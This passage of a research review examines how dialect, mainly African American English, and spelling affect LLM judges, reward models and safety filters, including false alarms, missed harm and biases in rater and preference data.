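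Pairwise verdicts can also change with the language of the text. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used 419 questions, each with one answer that objectively followed the instructions better. Translating the question and both answers into Chinese, or into a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts of four judges. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.8% to 72.8% in Chinese. But the judges showed no general preference for English. When Yin paired a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they mostly called a tie, and chose the Chinese version more often when they did not. Yin did not compare these results with English paraphrases, so some of the verdicts might have changed with any rewording.

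*Fairness or Fluency?* comes closest to isolating the effect of the user's turn, because it varied the language of the question separately from that of the answers. Seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. When both answers were in the same language, translating the answers generally affected accuracy more than translating the question. The paper appears to have swapped the labels on its formulas for the two effects, so this result should be treated with some caution, but a second test with consistent formulas led to the same conclusion.

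In that second test, one answer was in English and the other was in another language. When the question was in English, the judges mostly favoured the English answer, whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured the English answer, M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other one, and Prometheus 2 varied from language to language. Changing only the question's language can therefore change which answer some judges rank higher.

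This is evidence that the user's turn can affect a pairwise judge, but it is hard to extend to dialect. Someone who asks a question in French probably wants the answer in French, so some preference for the French answer is reasonable. But the surveys described earlier suggest that most people who write in AAE do not expect a reply in AAE. Asking in a less familiar language also didn't always make judges less accurate, since every judge in the second test became more accurate when the question was in French or Portuguese instead of English.

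### When the judge rates the writer

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) studied dialect using tweets rather than chatbot answers. The tweets, collected by Groenwold and colleagues, were in African American English (AAE) and paired with mainstream rewrites. Three language models rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. They gave the AAE versions higher ratings for negative traits and lower ratings for positive ones. The gap grew when a model rated both versions together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialect. The side-by-side effect was less consistent in other Llama models.

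The two tweets in this experiment represent two writers, but a pairwise judge of chatbot answers normally sees two answers to one user's question, so it has no second writer to compare. The side-by-side result therefore doesn't show that pairwise judges are more biased against dialect speakers than pointwise judges. It applies more directly to a system that ranks job applicants, or to a judge that grades several users' conversations in one prompt.

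The ratings of single tweets are more relevant because they show that a model can rate a writer poorly after one short text. It is still unknown whether a poor rating of the user affects the grade the model gives an answer written by someone else. It could raise the grade if the judge accepts a thin answer as good enough for that user.

### Familiarity and leniency

One explanation for such effects is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and perplexity measures how improbable, or surprising, the text is to it. Earlier research suggests that judges favour answers with low perplexity. If familiarity also matters for the question, the effect should depend on how unusual the wording is, whoever seems to have written it. The other explanation is leniency, meaning that the judge expects less when the writer seems to be at a disadvantage. In that case, the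 effect should depend on who the writer appears to be. The two explanations make different predictions for the same answer:

| Question | If familiarity matters | If the judge is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| In AAE | Grade changes | Grade rises |
| With random typing errors, equally surprising | Grade changes by about as much | Little change |
| In mainstream English, with "I left school at twelve" | Little change | Grade rises |
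| In rare legal vocabulary | Grade changes | No rise |

The familiarity column gives no direction because the evidence on direction conflicts. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, judges preferred the less surprising (lower perplexity) of two answers, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Language also had a separate effect. For the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

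Zhou, Resck and colleagues found the opposite direction across languages. They measured surprise by adding up the negative log-probability of every token in an answer, given the question. For the reward models, languages with more surprising text got higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. They then treated each score as a sum of four parts:

score = content + β · surprise + language + noise

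Here β is the change in score for each extra unit of surprise, and the language term is a fixed amount for each language. Adding the language term improved the prediction for every reward model, so surprise alone does not explain the scores. Within a single language, more surprising chat answers mostly scored lower. Familiarity seems to matter, but the direction of its effect depends on whether one compares languages or texts in the same language. A question in AAE with a mainstream answer is a different case, because only the question is unusual.

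For the judges, Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured uncertainty differently, by how much five sampled judgments of the same answer disagreed. Both of the judges they tested this way gave higher grades in languages with more disagreement, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. The researchers suggest that a judge applies a looser standard when it is uncertain what good writing looks like in a language. The ranking of languages fits this leniency towards unfamiliar text better than it fits leniency towards disadvantaged people, since Hebrew and Greek were among the most generously graded and neither suggests a disadvantaged writer.

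There is less evidence for leniency towards people. Kondapally and colleagues found harsher ratings for AAE, and naming the dialect made them harsher still, but the judges were rating the writer's own text. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, at least show that a judge's strictness can change separately from its ability to tell good from bad. They gave eight judges the same grading task in five degrees of politeness. One judge's scores changed a lot, but most judges' scores changed little. Where tone mattered, the pattern looked like a change in strictness. But they varied the tone of the developer's instructions, so this is only an analogy for the tone of a user's question.

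### What might help

The simplest precaution, used in *Lost in Translation*, is to show the judge a clean version of the question. This prevents the judge from reacting to spelling and grammar, but it makes the grade depend on the person or tool that cleans the question. A tool that turns "He been ate" into "He has just eaten" would make the judge mark the right answer wrong. Cleaning also hides information that a good answer might use, such as signs that the user struggles to read.

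If the judge misreads the user's question, a reference answer based on the correct reading should help, because the judge no longer has to work out the solution. It would help less with open-ended requests, where the judge still has to decide what suits the user. No one appears to have tested whether a reference answer, or an instruction to ignore the user's style, makes grades less sensitive to the user's dialect.

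Related instructions have had mixed results. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, added features such as irrelevant citations and needless length to good answers. A detailed rubric lowered grades overall compared with a one-line instruction, but the penalty for these features stayed about the same. Kondapally and colleagues tried a prompt meant to reduce dialect bias. It usually narrowed the gap, but results varied between runs and with the prompt's wording.

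An instruction that works for one judge may also fail for another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages. For identical texts, translating the grading instructions into the language of the text raised the average grade Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The choice of prompt explained about 1% of the variation in scores, while the combination of prompt and judge explained nearly 6%. A developer who wants a judge to ignore dialect would therefore have to test the instruction on that judge.

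Retraining is another option. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give an AAE tweet the same trait ratings as its mainstream version. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated the tweets separately, but the gains were inconsistent when both versions appeared together. The method treats the mainstream rating as correct, so any error in that rating carries over to the AAE version.

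A developer can also correct the grades afterwards. Zhou, Resck and colleagues adjusted for each language's usual score level, which reduced the gaps in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The rest remained partly because translation raised or lowered some answers' scores more than others, which a single correction per language can't fix. The method also has to identify the language, and it failed on text that mixed Hindi and English. Dialect would be even harder to correct for, since the same person may use many AAE features in one message and none in the next.

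Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ba and colleagues point out that judges trained on similar data can agree for the same wrong reason. Their method identifies unreliable verdicts partly by checking how much the judges' preferences depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time, but only 19.5% of the time in the half that the method rated most reliable. A developer could add a dialect version of each question as another condition. However, the method estimates only one shift for each judge and condition, towards or away from the answer labelled A. If a judge came to prefer plainer answers after dialect questions, the shifts towards and away from A would tend to cancel out unless the plainer answer usually had the same label, and the method would mostly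 miss the effect.

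## Whether the same answer is rated less safe

Developers also score answers for harmlessness, or how safe they are. They may use a reward model, an LLM judge with safety instructions, or a guard model, which is a classifier trained to catch harmful text. A quality score depends mainly on what the user asked for, but a harmlessness score also depends on why the user seems to be asking and what could happen if they follow the advice. Instructions for opening a locked car help an owner who has lost the key, but they also help a thief. Advice to skip meals for a day is fine for most people but dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

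The scorer usually has to infer the user's intent from the question, and some developers build that guess into their training data. *WildReward* (2026), a method for training reward models on real conversations, uses a language model to check for refusals. The same refusal counts as correct if the checker classifies the question as harmful, and as a mistake if it classifies the question as safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which prompts labelled harmless get a reward that favours helping over refusing. A harmless question in dialect would not get that reward if it had been mislabelled as harmful.

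### Two ways to misread a question

Dialect could cause two opposite errors. The scorer may misclassify a harmless question as hostile and score a refusal above a helpful answer. Or it may fail to detect that a question is risky and give a harmful answer a good score.

Both errors fit into one small model. Let p be the probability, in the scorer's estimate, that the question is harmful. Suppose that an answer that does what the user asks is worth 2 points if the question is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, while a refusal is worth 0 and 1. The expected scores are:

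helpful answer = 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

refusal = p

The helpful answer leads as long as p is below 0.4.

In the harmless case, a cook might write "These wings finna kill em at the cookout. How long I fry em?" In African American English (AAE), the first sentence means that the wings will be a hit. A scorer might put p at 0.1 for a mainstream version and at 0.5 for the original, because of the word "kill". In the risky case, someone might ask how to read a partner's private messages in secret. The scorer could put p at 0.9 for the mainstream version but only 0.3 for the dialect one, because it fails to recognize the request.

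| Question | p | Helpful answer | Refusal | Chance of preferring the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken wings, mainstream | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Chicken wings, dialect | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Private messages, mainstream | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Private messages, dialect | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

A change in p moves the two scores in opposite directions, so it always changes the gap between them. GRPO and best-of-n selection cancel a shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt, but they would pass this error on to the chatbot. The order of the answers changes only if p crosses 0.4. If p had moved from 0.01 to 0.2 on the chicken wings question, the helpful answer would still score a full point higher. Reversals are therefore most likely on questions that already sound a little risky, such as those about medicines, drugs, sex or the police.

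### Filters that read only the user's text

No published study seems to have scored the same answer for safety after a dialect question and after its mainstream version. Zang and colleagues' safety prompts contained typing errors, not dialect. Mire and colleagues found reward models choosing unsafe answers, but software had converted those answers into dialect as well as the prompts. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that label a single text as harmful or not. This evidence can show whether dialect changes something like p, but not how it affects an answer's score.

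*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the best-known results, which are from 2019 and concern social media posts. In one study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English (AAE). In another, classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets all predicted abuse substantially more often in AAE than in mainstream English. These classifiers are much simpler than current language models, and the labels they were trained on may have been biased.

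*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) has newer data on both kinds of error, from software that screens requests to image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in five varieties of English, then ran every version through two open text filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's Moderation API. The percentages in the table are calculated from their results. A false alarm is a harmless request that the filter flags, and a miss is a harmful request that it lets through.

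| Variety | NSFW-T false alarms | NSFW-T misses | LatentGuard false alarms | LatentGuard misses | OpenAI misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream American | 15.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 71.8 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 74.6 |

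OpenAI's filter almost never flagged a harmless request in any variety (0.25% at most), but it missed slightly more harmful ones in dialect. NSFW-T's false alarms doubled on AAE, but its misses fell by about as much as its false alarms rose, so it was no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It behaved as if its cut-off for flagging a request had been lowered, and a higher cut-off for AAE could in principle undo that. NSFW-T did worse on Chicano English, where its false alarms rose by 28 points while its misses fell by only 4.5, and changing the cut-off would not fix that.

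LatentGuard missed fewer harmful requests when they were written in dialect, in four of the five varieties. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, but LatentGuard is meant to flag harmful requests. The clearer sign of a problem is that its false alarms roughly doubled for African American and Singaporean English, though from a low level.

The researchers also tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unusual text. They added random typing errors to the mainstream requests until an embedding model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a point, so unusual text in general doesn't explain its reaction to AAE. For example, NSFW-T gave a request for a picture of a boy on a skateboard a toxicity score of 0.05. The score was 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in a dialect version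 that mentioned "a sick jump trick". The results for the other two filters are less clear. Typing errors alone raised LatentGuard's false alarms by 2.5 to 5.2 points, more than dialect did for three of the five varieties. They also account for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point increase in the miss rate of OpenAI's filter on Jamaican English.

No native speakers checked the rewritten requests. A second language model translated them back into mainstream English, and automatic scorers found little change in meaning or toxicity. But the embedding model gave the harmless requests in Chicano English a similarity of only 0.61 to their originals, compared with an average of 0.56 between two different mainstream requests from the same category. These requests also show the largest effect in the table, so that effect is the most likely to come partly from the rewriting.

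More varied training data may help a lot. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on mainstream requests, its false-alarm rates for dialect and mainstream requests differed by 11.5 points on average. The gap fell to 5.2 points when dialect made up 0.5% of the training data, and to nearly zero at 1%. But the task was easy. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and the filter classified nearly all of them correctly once its training data included some dialect. A safety scorer for open conversation would probably need more dialect data.

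### Language models as toxicity judges

General language models have the same difficulty when they classify text. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, took 3,000 social media posts, 600 of them hateful, and had a Llama model rewrite them in five varieties. Four models then classified each version. Rewriting a post in AAE reversed the classification for 8.5% of posts with GPT-4 Turbo, 10.1% with Llama 3 70B, 14.4% with Llama 3 8B and 20.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stating that an African American person had written the post reversed only 2.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's classifications.

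These reversals don't seem specific to stigmatized speech. A British version ("Blimey, mate") reversed 10.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, more than AAE did. The comparison also had no control with ordinary paraphrases, so some of the reversals might occur with any rewording.

The direction of the reversals is harder to interpret. According to the results section, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B mostly kept calling harmless posts harmless but often changed their verdict on hateful posts to "not hateful" when the posts were rewritten in dialect. The paper's introduction, however, reports more reversals among harmless posts. Some of the "not hateful" verdicts may be correct rather than missed harm, because the rewriting model sometimes removed the hate. In one example, a wish to shoot children became a complaint that they needed a "good ol' fashioned British bashing". In another 372 cases, the model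 returned a refusal instead of a rewritten post, and "not hateful" would be the right verdict for a refusal. If all of those came from hateful posts, they would make up one in eight of the hateful rewrites.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, give a more reassuring figure. They had three small language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten language groups, with software like that described earlier producing the English dialects. They calculated a judge's dialectal consistency from its accuracy on the standard variety and on each of m dialects:

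consistency = 1 − (1/m) Σ |accuracy on standard − accuracy on dialect|

The three judges scored 96.1%, 97.7% and 97.8% for English, so dialect changed their accuracy by only 2 to 4 points on average. All three were most accurate on standard English.

A judge can score high on this measure of consistency even if its verdicts change. One that got 50 of 100 statements right in standard English and a different 50 right in dialect would score 100%. This is a practical worry because the judges agreed with human ratings only about 49% of the time across all varieties. The measure also treats false alarms and missed harm alike. The instructions also told the judges that the statements were in various dialects and asked them to rate the effect of the dialect, which ordinary safety instructions don't do.

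Filters can also miss harmful text because they don't recognise local vocabulary. *LionGuard* (2024) presents a classifier trained for Singapore, which recognised local terms of abuse that general filters did not. It caught 81% of the harmful texts in its test, while OpenAI's Moderation API caught 56%. It also raised more false alarms. Of the texts it flagged, 63% were harmful, compared with 74% for OpenAI's filter. The comparison shows that local training data can help a filter catch more harmful text, but it doesn't measure how much worse OpenAI's filter is on Singaporean English than on mainstream English.

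Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, argue that false alarms and missed harm have the same cause. A system that identifies harm by its wording will flag harmless text that shares the wording and pass harmful text that doesn't. They cite a 2021 test in which four classifiers correctly passed only 18% to 40% of sentences that used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, but almost all sentences with harmless swearing. The classifiers had presumably seen plenty of harmless swearing in training, and few friendly uses of slurs.

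If they are right, adjusting a filter's sensitivity can only reduce one error by increasing the other. A less sensitive filter stops flagging a dialect's harmless phrases, but it also protects the dialect's speakers less. Their test covered five open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than native speakers at separating harmful texts from similar-looking harmless ones. But they found both errors concentrated in the same language for only one system, and they did not test dialects of English. A common cause of both errors is plausible for dialect. The figures for NSFW-T on Chicano English fit that explanation, but those for AAE look more like a shift in sensitivity.

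None of these studies tested learner's English or low-literacy spelling.

### Judges that also see the answer

A scorer that misjudges a prompt can still judge the answer correctly. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 answers from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labeled "malicious" were safe, usually because the model responded without doing what the prompt asked. Guard models given the answer scored up to 0.885 on a measure of how well they found harmful cases (1 is perfect), while those given only the prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.51. A scorer that has the answer may rely less on the user's wording, because the answer is much better evidence.

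Many guard models are also instructed to judge only the answer. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) explain in *Guarding the Meaning* that this is meant to separate what the user wanted from what the chatbot did. If a guard followed the instruction perfectly, the user's dialect could not affect its rating, but the guard could also no longer distinguish the car's owner from the thief.

Guard models' safety scores can change easily with the wording of the answer. One gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to paraphrase answers, then tested six guard models on them. Of the answers a guard had rated unsafe with high confidence, between 36% and 75% were rated safe in at least one paraphrase. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe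 changed to unsafe. Each answer had several paraphrases, so the chance that any single rewording changes the rating is lower. The study did not reword the questions, but a guard that scores the same refusal differently when it is reworded may also score an answer differently when the question is in dialect.

LLM judges disagree widely about how risky a question is, even in mainstream English. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 300 requests for advice or automated decisions in fields like finance. Llama 3.3 70B rated 81% of them safe. Gemma 3 27B rated 13% safe and put most of the rest in a middle category for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. So for many everyday questions, p depends heavily on the judge, and dialect could have a large effect on it too.

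They then translated the questions and answers into five other languages and compared each judge's verdicts. The safety verdicts agreed at least 80% of the time, but a judge that calls nearly everything safe would reach much of that agreement by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored between 0.09 and 0.58 on the advice questions, excluding one judge that gave the same verdict every time. On questions about violence and crime, they scored between 0.37 and 0.80. This fits the small model above. A request for help with a violent crime has a p close to 1 in any language, while a question about investing a pension has a p nearer the middle, where a small change can reverse the verdict. However, translation also changed the answers, so the judges may have been reacting to those changes.

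A future test of dialect would have to keep the judge's instructions fixed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of one judge's instructions and found that the share of answers rated harmful changed by up to 24.2 percentage points. The miss rate of OpenAI's filter was only 3 points higher for AAE than for mainstream English, but those extra misses affect only some users, while a badly worded instruction affects all of them.

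### When the user seems vulnerable

Some people would say that a safety score should change with the user. The best evidence for this comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific user whose profile it was given. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles, which included details such as income, debt, illness and isolation.

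For the most vulnerable users, ratings of identical answers dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable, they stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. In a second experiment, the users mentioned up to five of these facts in their questions. The chatbots' answers for highly vulnerable users improved to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. No human experts checked o3's ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

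This is a good argument for giving a judge facts about the user, but a much weaker one for letting the judge guess them from spelling. Suppose that 10% of users are highly vulnerable and that bad spelling is twice as common among them as among other users. A badly spelled question comes from a vulnerable user about 18% of the time (0.2 / 1.1). If an answer deserves a 3 for vulnerable users and a 5 for everyone else, its fair average is 4.80 over all users and 4.64 over the bad spellers. Spelling would therefore justify a drop of 0.16 points rather than the full 2. Dialect would justify less, because it isn't evidence of a person's health or debts, and any link it has with poverty describes a group rather than the individual user.

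Age is the best reason for an exception. A child could have written "My sistar is sik", and an answer about medicines that is safe for an adult may not be safe for a nine-year-old alone with a sick sister. It is reasonable for a judge to give a higher score to an answer that tells the user to fetch an adult or call a doctor, even though most people who spell like this are adults.

The kind of caution the score rewards also matters. Kempermann and colleagues point out that vulnerable people often face barriers to professional advice, which makes chatbots more important to them. A warning that people on insulin should not skip meals protects those who need it and adds only one sentence for everyone else to read. A refusal leaves the user without advice, and someone without a doctor may have nowhere else to ask. So it is defensible for bad spelling to raise the score of an answer with the warning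 above that of one without it. But if bad spelling raises the score of a refusal above both, the judge has made the same error as with the chicken wings.

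## How raters and their guidelines could put the difference there

A reward model learns from preference data, so the obvious possible sources of a dialect effect are the people who chose between the answers and the instructions they followed. But the data may also contain too few dialect prompts, the language model underlying the reward model may itself be biased, and in many datasets another model chose between the answers. There is some evidence on each of these causes, but hardly any of it comes from people comparing chatbot answers to questions in dialect.

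### What a comparison can teach

A preference record compares two answers to the same prompt, so it can't show that answers to one person's questions deserve lower scores than answers to another's. A rater who dislikes a user's spelling but still picks the better answer produces the same record as a rater who never noticed the spelling. Raters can cause a ranking change by choosing a different answer when the user writes in dialect, but they can't directly cause a prompt-wide shift unless they rate single answers.

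Comparisons could still produce a shift by accident. A reward model reads the prompt and the answer as one continuous text. Raters presumably prefer answers without spelling mistakes, so the model learns to penalize misspellings. If it learns a penalty of 0.5 points and applies it to the user's mistakes as well as the answer's, every answer to a badly spelled question loses half a point, and more comparisons would not correct this. No one appears to have tested this mechanism. If it operates, a shift against people who misspell could arise even when raters aren't biased against them.

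The same reasoning applies to the higher scores that Demir and colleagues found when a prompt said "white" or "male". Most of that difference was common to all answers, so if the reward model learned only from comparisons, its raters' choices can't be the direct cause.

### Too few dialect prompts

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models do worse on African American English (AAE) partly because their training data contains so little of it. To check, they identified the public preference datasets used to train 13 of their 17 reward models, sampled up to 30,000 records from each dataset and ran the texts through the dialect-estimating software described earlier. The average AAE estimates for the 13 models' data ranged from 0.05 to 0.08.

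These averages measure how closely the texts resemble AAE, though they are often read as the percentage of texts written in it. In the same study, the mainstream answers averaged 0.06 and the real AAE tweets 0.39. If every text in a dataset resembled one or the other, an average of 0.08 would mean that about 6% of the texts were in AAE, and an average of 0.05 would mean that none were. Even the 6% is doubtful, because mainstream rewrites of the AAE tweets averaged 0.19, so a casual tone or a typical Twitter subject may raise the score without any dialect. The averages also combine prompts and answers, so they are a poor guide to how many users wrote in AAE. They are good evidence that AAE is rare in this data, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 3% share from almost none.

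Scarce data makes scores less reliable but doesn't necessarily push them in one direction. Suppose raters would choose A over B 73% of the time however the user writes, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0. A reward model estimating this gap from 1,000 comparisons would typically be off by about 0.07 points. With ten comparisons, it would typically be off by about 0.7, and would be about as likely to overestimate the gap as to underestimate it. In practice, the model also learns from mainstream prompts, which helps when the right ranking is the same for both kinds of prompt.

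Random errors should therefore differ from one reward model to the next, unless the models share training data, as many do. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) used eight reward models to score expert-written abstracts from eight academic fields. All eight models gave some fields higher average scores than others. The pattern across fields for Nvidia's Nemotron model correlated above 0.8 with the patterns for five of the other seven. The test didn't involve dialect, but it shows that separately built reward models can have very similar unplanned preferences. Finding the same dialect gap in ten models would be much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

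A shortage of dialect examples pushes a model's errors in one direction when the model consistently misreads the dialect. For example, a model that has never seen "kill em" used as praise may read it as violence every time, and it needs dialect examples to learn otherwise.

A difference can also arise when one dialect appears more often in harmful records. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier may learn to link AAE with abuse even from perfect labels. Suppose every label in a developer's safety data is correct, and 80 of the 100 AAE prompts are harmful, compared with half of the mainstream prompts. For a prompt with no other clue, the best estimate of p, the probability of harm in the small model of safety scoring above, is 0.8 in AAE and 0.5 in mainstream English. In that model, the refusal then outscores the helpful answer by 2.0 points after the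 AAE prompt and by 0.5 after the mainstream one.

Older data on offensive tweets has an extreme form of this flaw. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined about 25,000 tweets that other researchers had gathered by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". Among tweets without that label, a classifier trained on the collection called 46% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on the AAE tweets overall (94% against 88%), which is possible only if at least 87% of them carried the label. A classifier trained on such a collection will tend to associate AAE with offence whoever does the labelling, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the problem came from the search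 and how much from the raters.

### How raters judge dialect

In a separate test of raters, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. Five workers judged each tweet. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the dialect that software had assigned to it and was told to treat dialect as a hint of the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly.

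With no hint, workers answered "yes" in 42.5% of judgments about whether an AAE tweet could offend someone. That share fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. On a scale where "no" is 0, "maybe" is 0.5 and "yes" is 1, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. The average for whether the tweets offended the workers themselves fell clearly only when they considered race, from 0.33 to 0.25.

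The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so some of the original labels depended on what the raters didn't know or hadn't thought about. The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. Three quarters of the raters were White, and Sap and colleagues note that wanting not to seem prejudiced may have affected their answers. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), says that telling raters about dialect or race can sometimes strengthen their biases instead of suppressing them.

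In a follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people about their beliefs and had them rate 15 hand-picked posts, some of them harmless posts in AAE. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They were less likely to rate posts with anti-Black content as racist, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.574, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Black and White raters did not clearly differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which surprised the researchers.

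In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, some with swearing or slurs. Conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and ratings of racism was more than twice as strong for posts containing a reclaimed slur. The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a commercial toxicity filter. For AAE posts, the correlation between Perspective's scores and the ratings was 0.14 higher for raters who believe in one correct English than for those who don't.

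Raters' knowledge of the dialect seems to have mattered more than who they were. These results don't support the idea that prejudiced raters are the main source of the problem, at least for ordinary posts without slurs. Expertise in labelling may not be enough to prevent the problem. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), a classifier trained on expert labels still flagged tweets in black-aligned English as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. The same paper notes that the raters for a 2018 dataset lived in Venezuela, and that the dataset's creators had not considered whether this affected the labels or whether the raters knew enough English.

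All these raters labelled posts rather than comparing two chatbot answers, so the findings don't necessarily carry over to that task. A rater who finds a user's message crude will still choose the same answer unless the crudeness changes what a good answer would be, which it rarely should on questions about cooking or algebra. But a rater who mistakes a harmless message for a hostile one may well prefer the refusal, so the tweet studies apply most directly to preference data about safety.

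### Who the raters are

Little is known about the people who compare answers. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. The largest recent human preference datasets to be released come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Mire and colleagues found little public information about the raters behind popular datasets, and they name PRISM as a notable exception. Over 1,500 people around the world talked to language models for PRISM, judged the answers, and reported their ethnicity, education, religion and English proficiency, among other things.

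PRISM participants judged answers to their own questions, so no one had to interpret a stranger's dialect. Commercial projects often have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. Lambert describes an open debate about whether the same person should do both, because people may favour answers that flatter them. Dialect is a good reason to combine the jobs, because whoever wrote "He been ate" knows what it means. If someone else judges the answers, the recorded preference depends on whether that person knows it too. But when raters write their own prompts, a pool with no AAE speakers will produce no AAE prompts.

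### What the guidelines ask for

Annotation guidelines could create a dialect effect even among raters who follow them perfectly. Take the two answers about the sister without insurance, the dense one (A) and the plain one with the same facts (B). One guideline tells raters to prefer the clearer, more professional answer. "Clearer" and "more professional" pull in different directions here, but suppose raters give more weight to the second and choose A. Another guideline tells them to choose the answer that best fits this user. The label now depends on how the user writes, and on what the rater makes of it:

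| User's writing | "More professional" | "Fit the user", rater knows AAE | "Fit the user", rater mistakes AAE for poor schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | A | A | A |
| AAE | A | A | B |
| Low-literacy spelling | A | B | B |

If raters follow a guideline to ignore who the user is, the ranking doesn't change, even for a user who can't read answer A. If they follow a guideline to adapt to the user, the ranking changes when the prompt has low-literacy spelling, which may be what the developer wants. It also changes when the prompt is in AAE and the rater misunderstands the dialect, which the developer should not want. A ranking change in the finished reward model therefore doesn't show that raters ignored their instructions, since they may have followed them carefully but with the wrong idea of who was asking.

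Most guidelines are private, though Lambert cites a set that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. Detailed instructions don't guarantee fair labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* points out that some creators of hate-speech datasets gave raters detailed definitions of toxicity and others chose raters for their liberal views, but researchers still found bias against AAE in some of this data. Lambert observes that some biases in preference data, such as a taste for flattery, come from human habits that developers rarely think to mention in their criteria. Raters' reactions to dialect could easily be another such habit.

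Written instructions for model raters are easier to inspect. Of those described earlier, the *Arena-Hard Auto* prompt could count against dialect, while Demir and colleagues' rubric penalizes talking down to a group. Some developers write a constitution, a fixed set of principles that a model applies when it compares answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues object in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that this bypasses human disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values. But a disagreement over what habitual "be" or "been" means has a right answer, so a sentence explaining the usage to every rater would settle it.

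### Changing who does the rating

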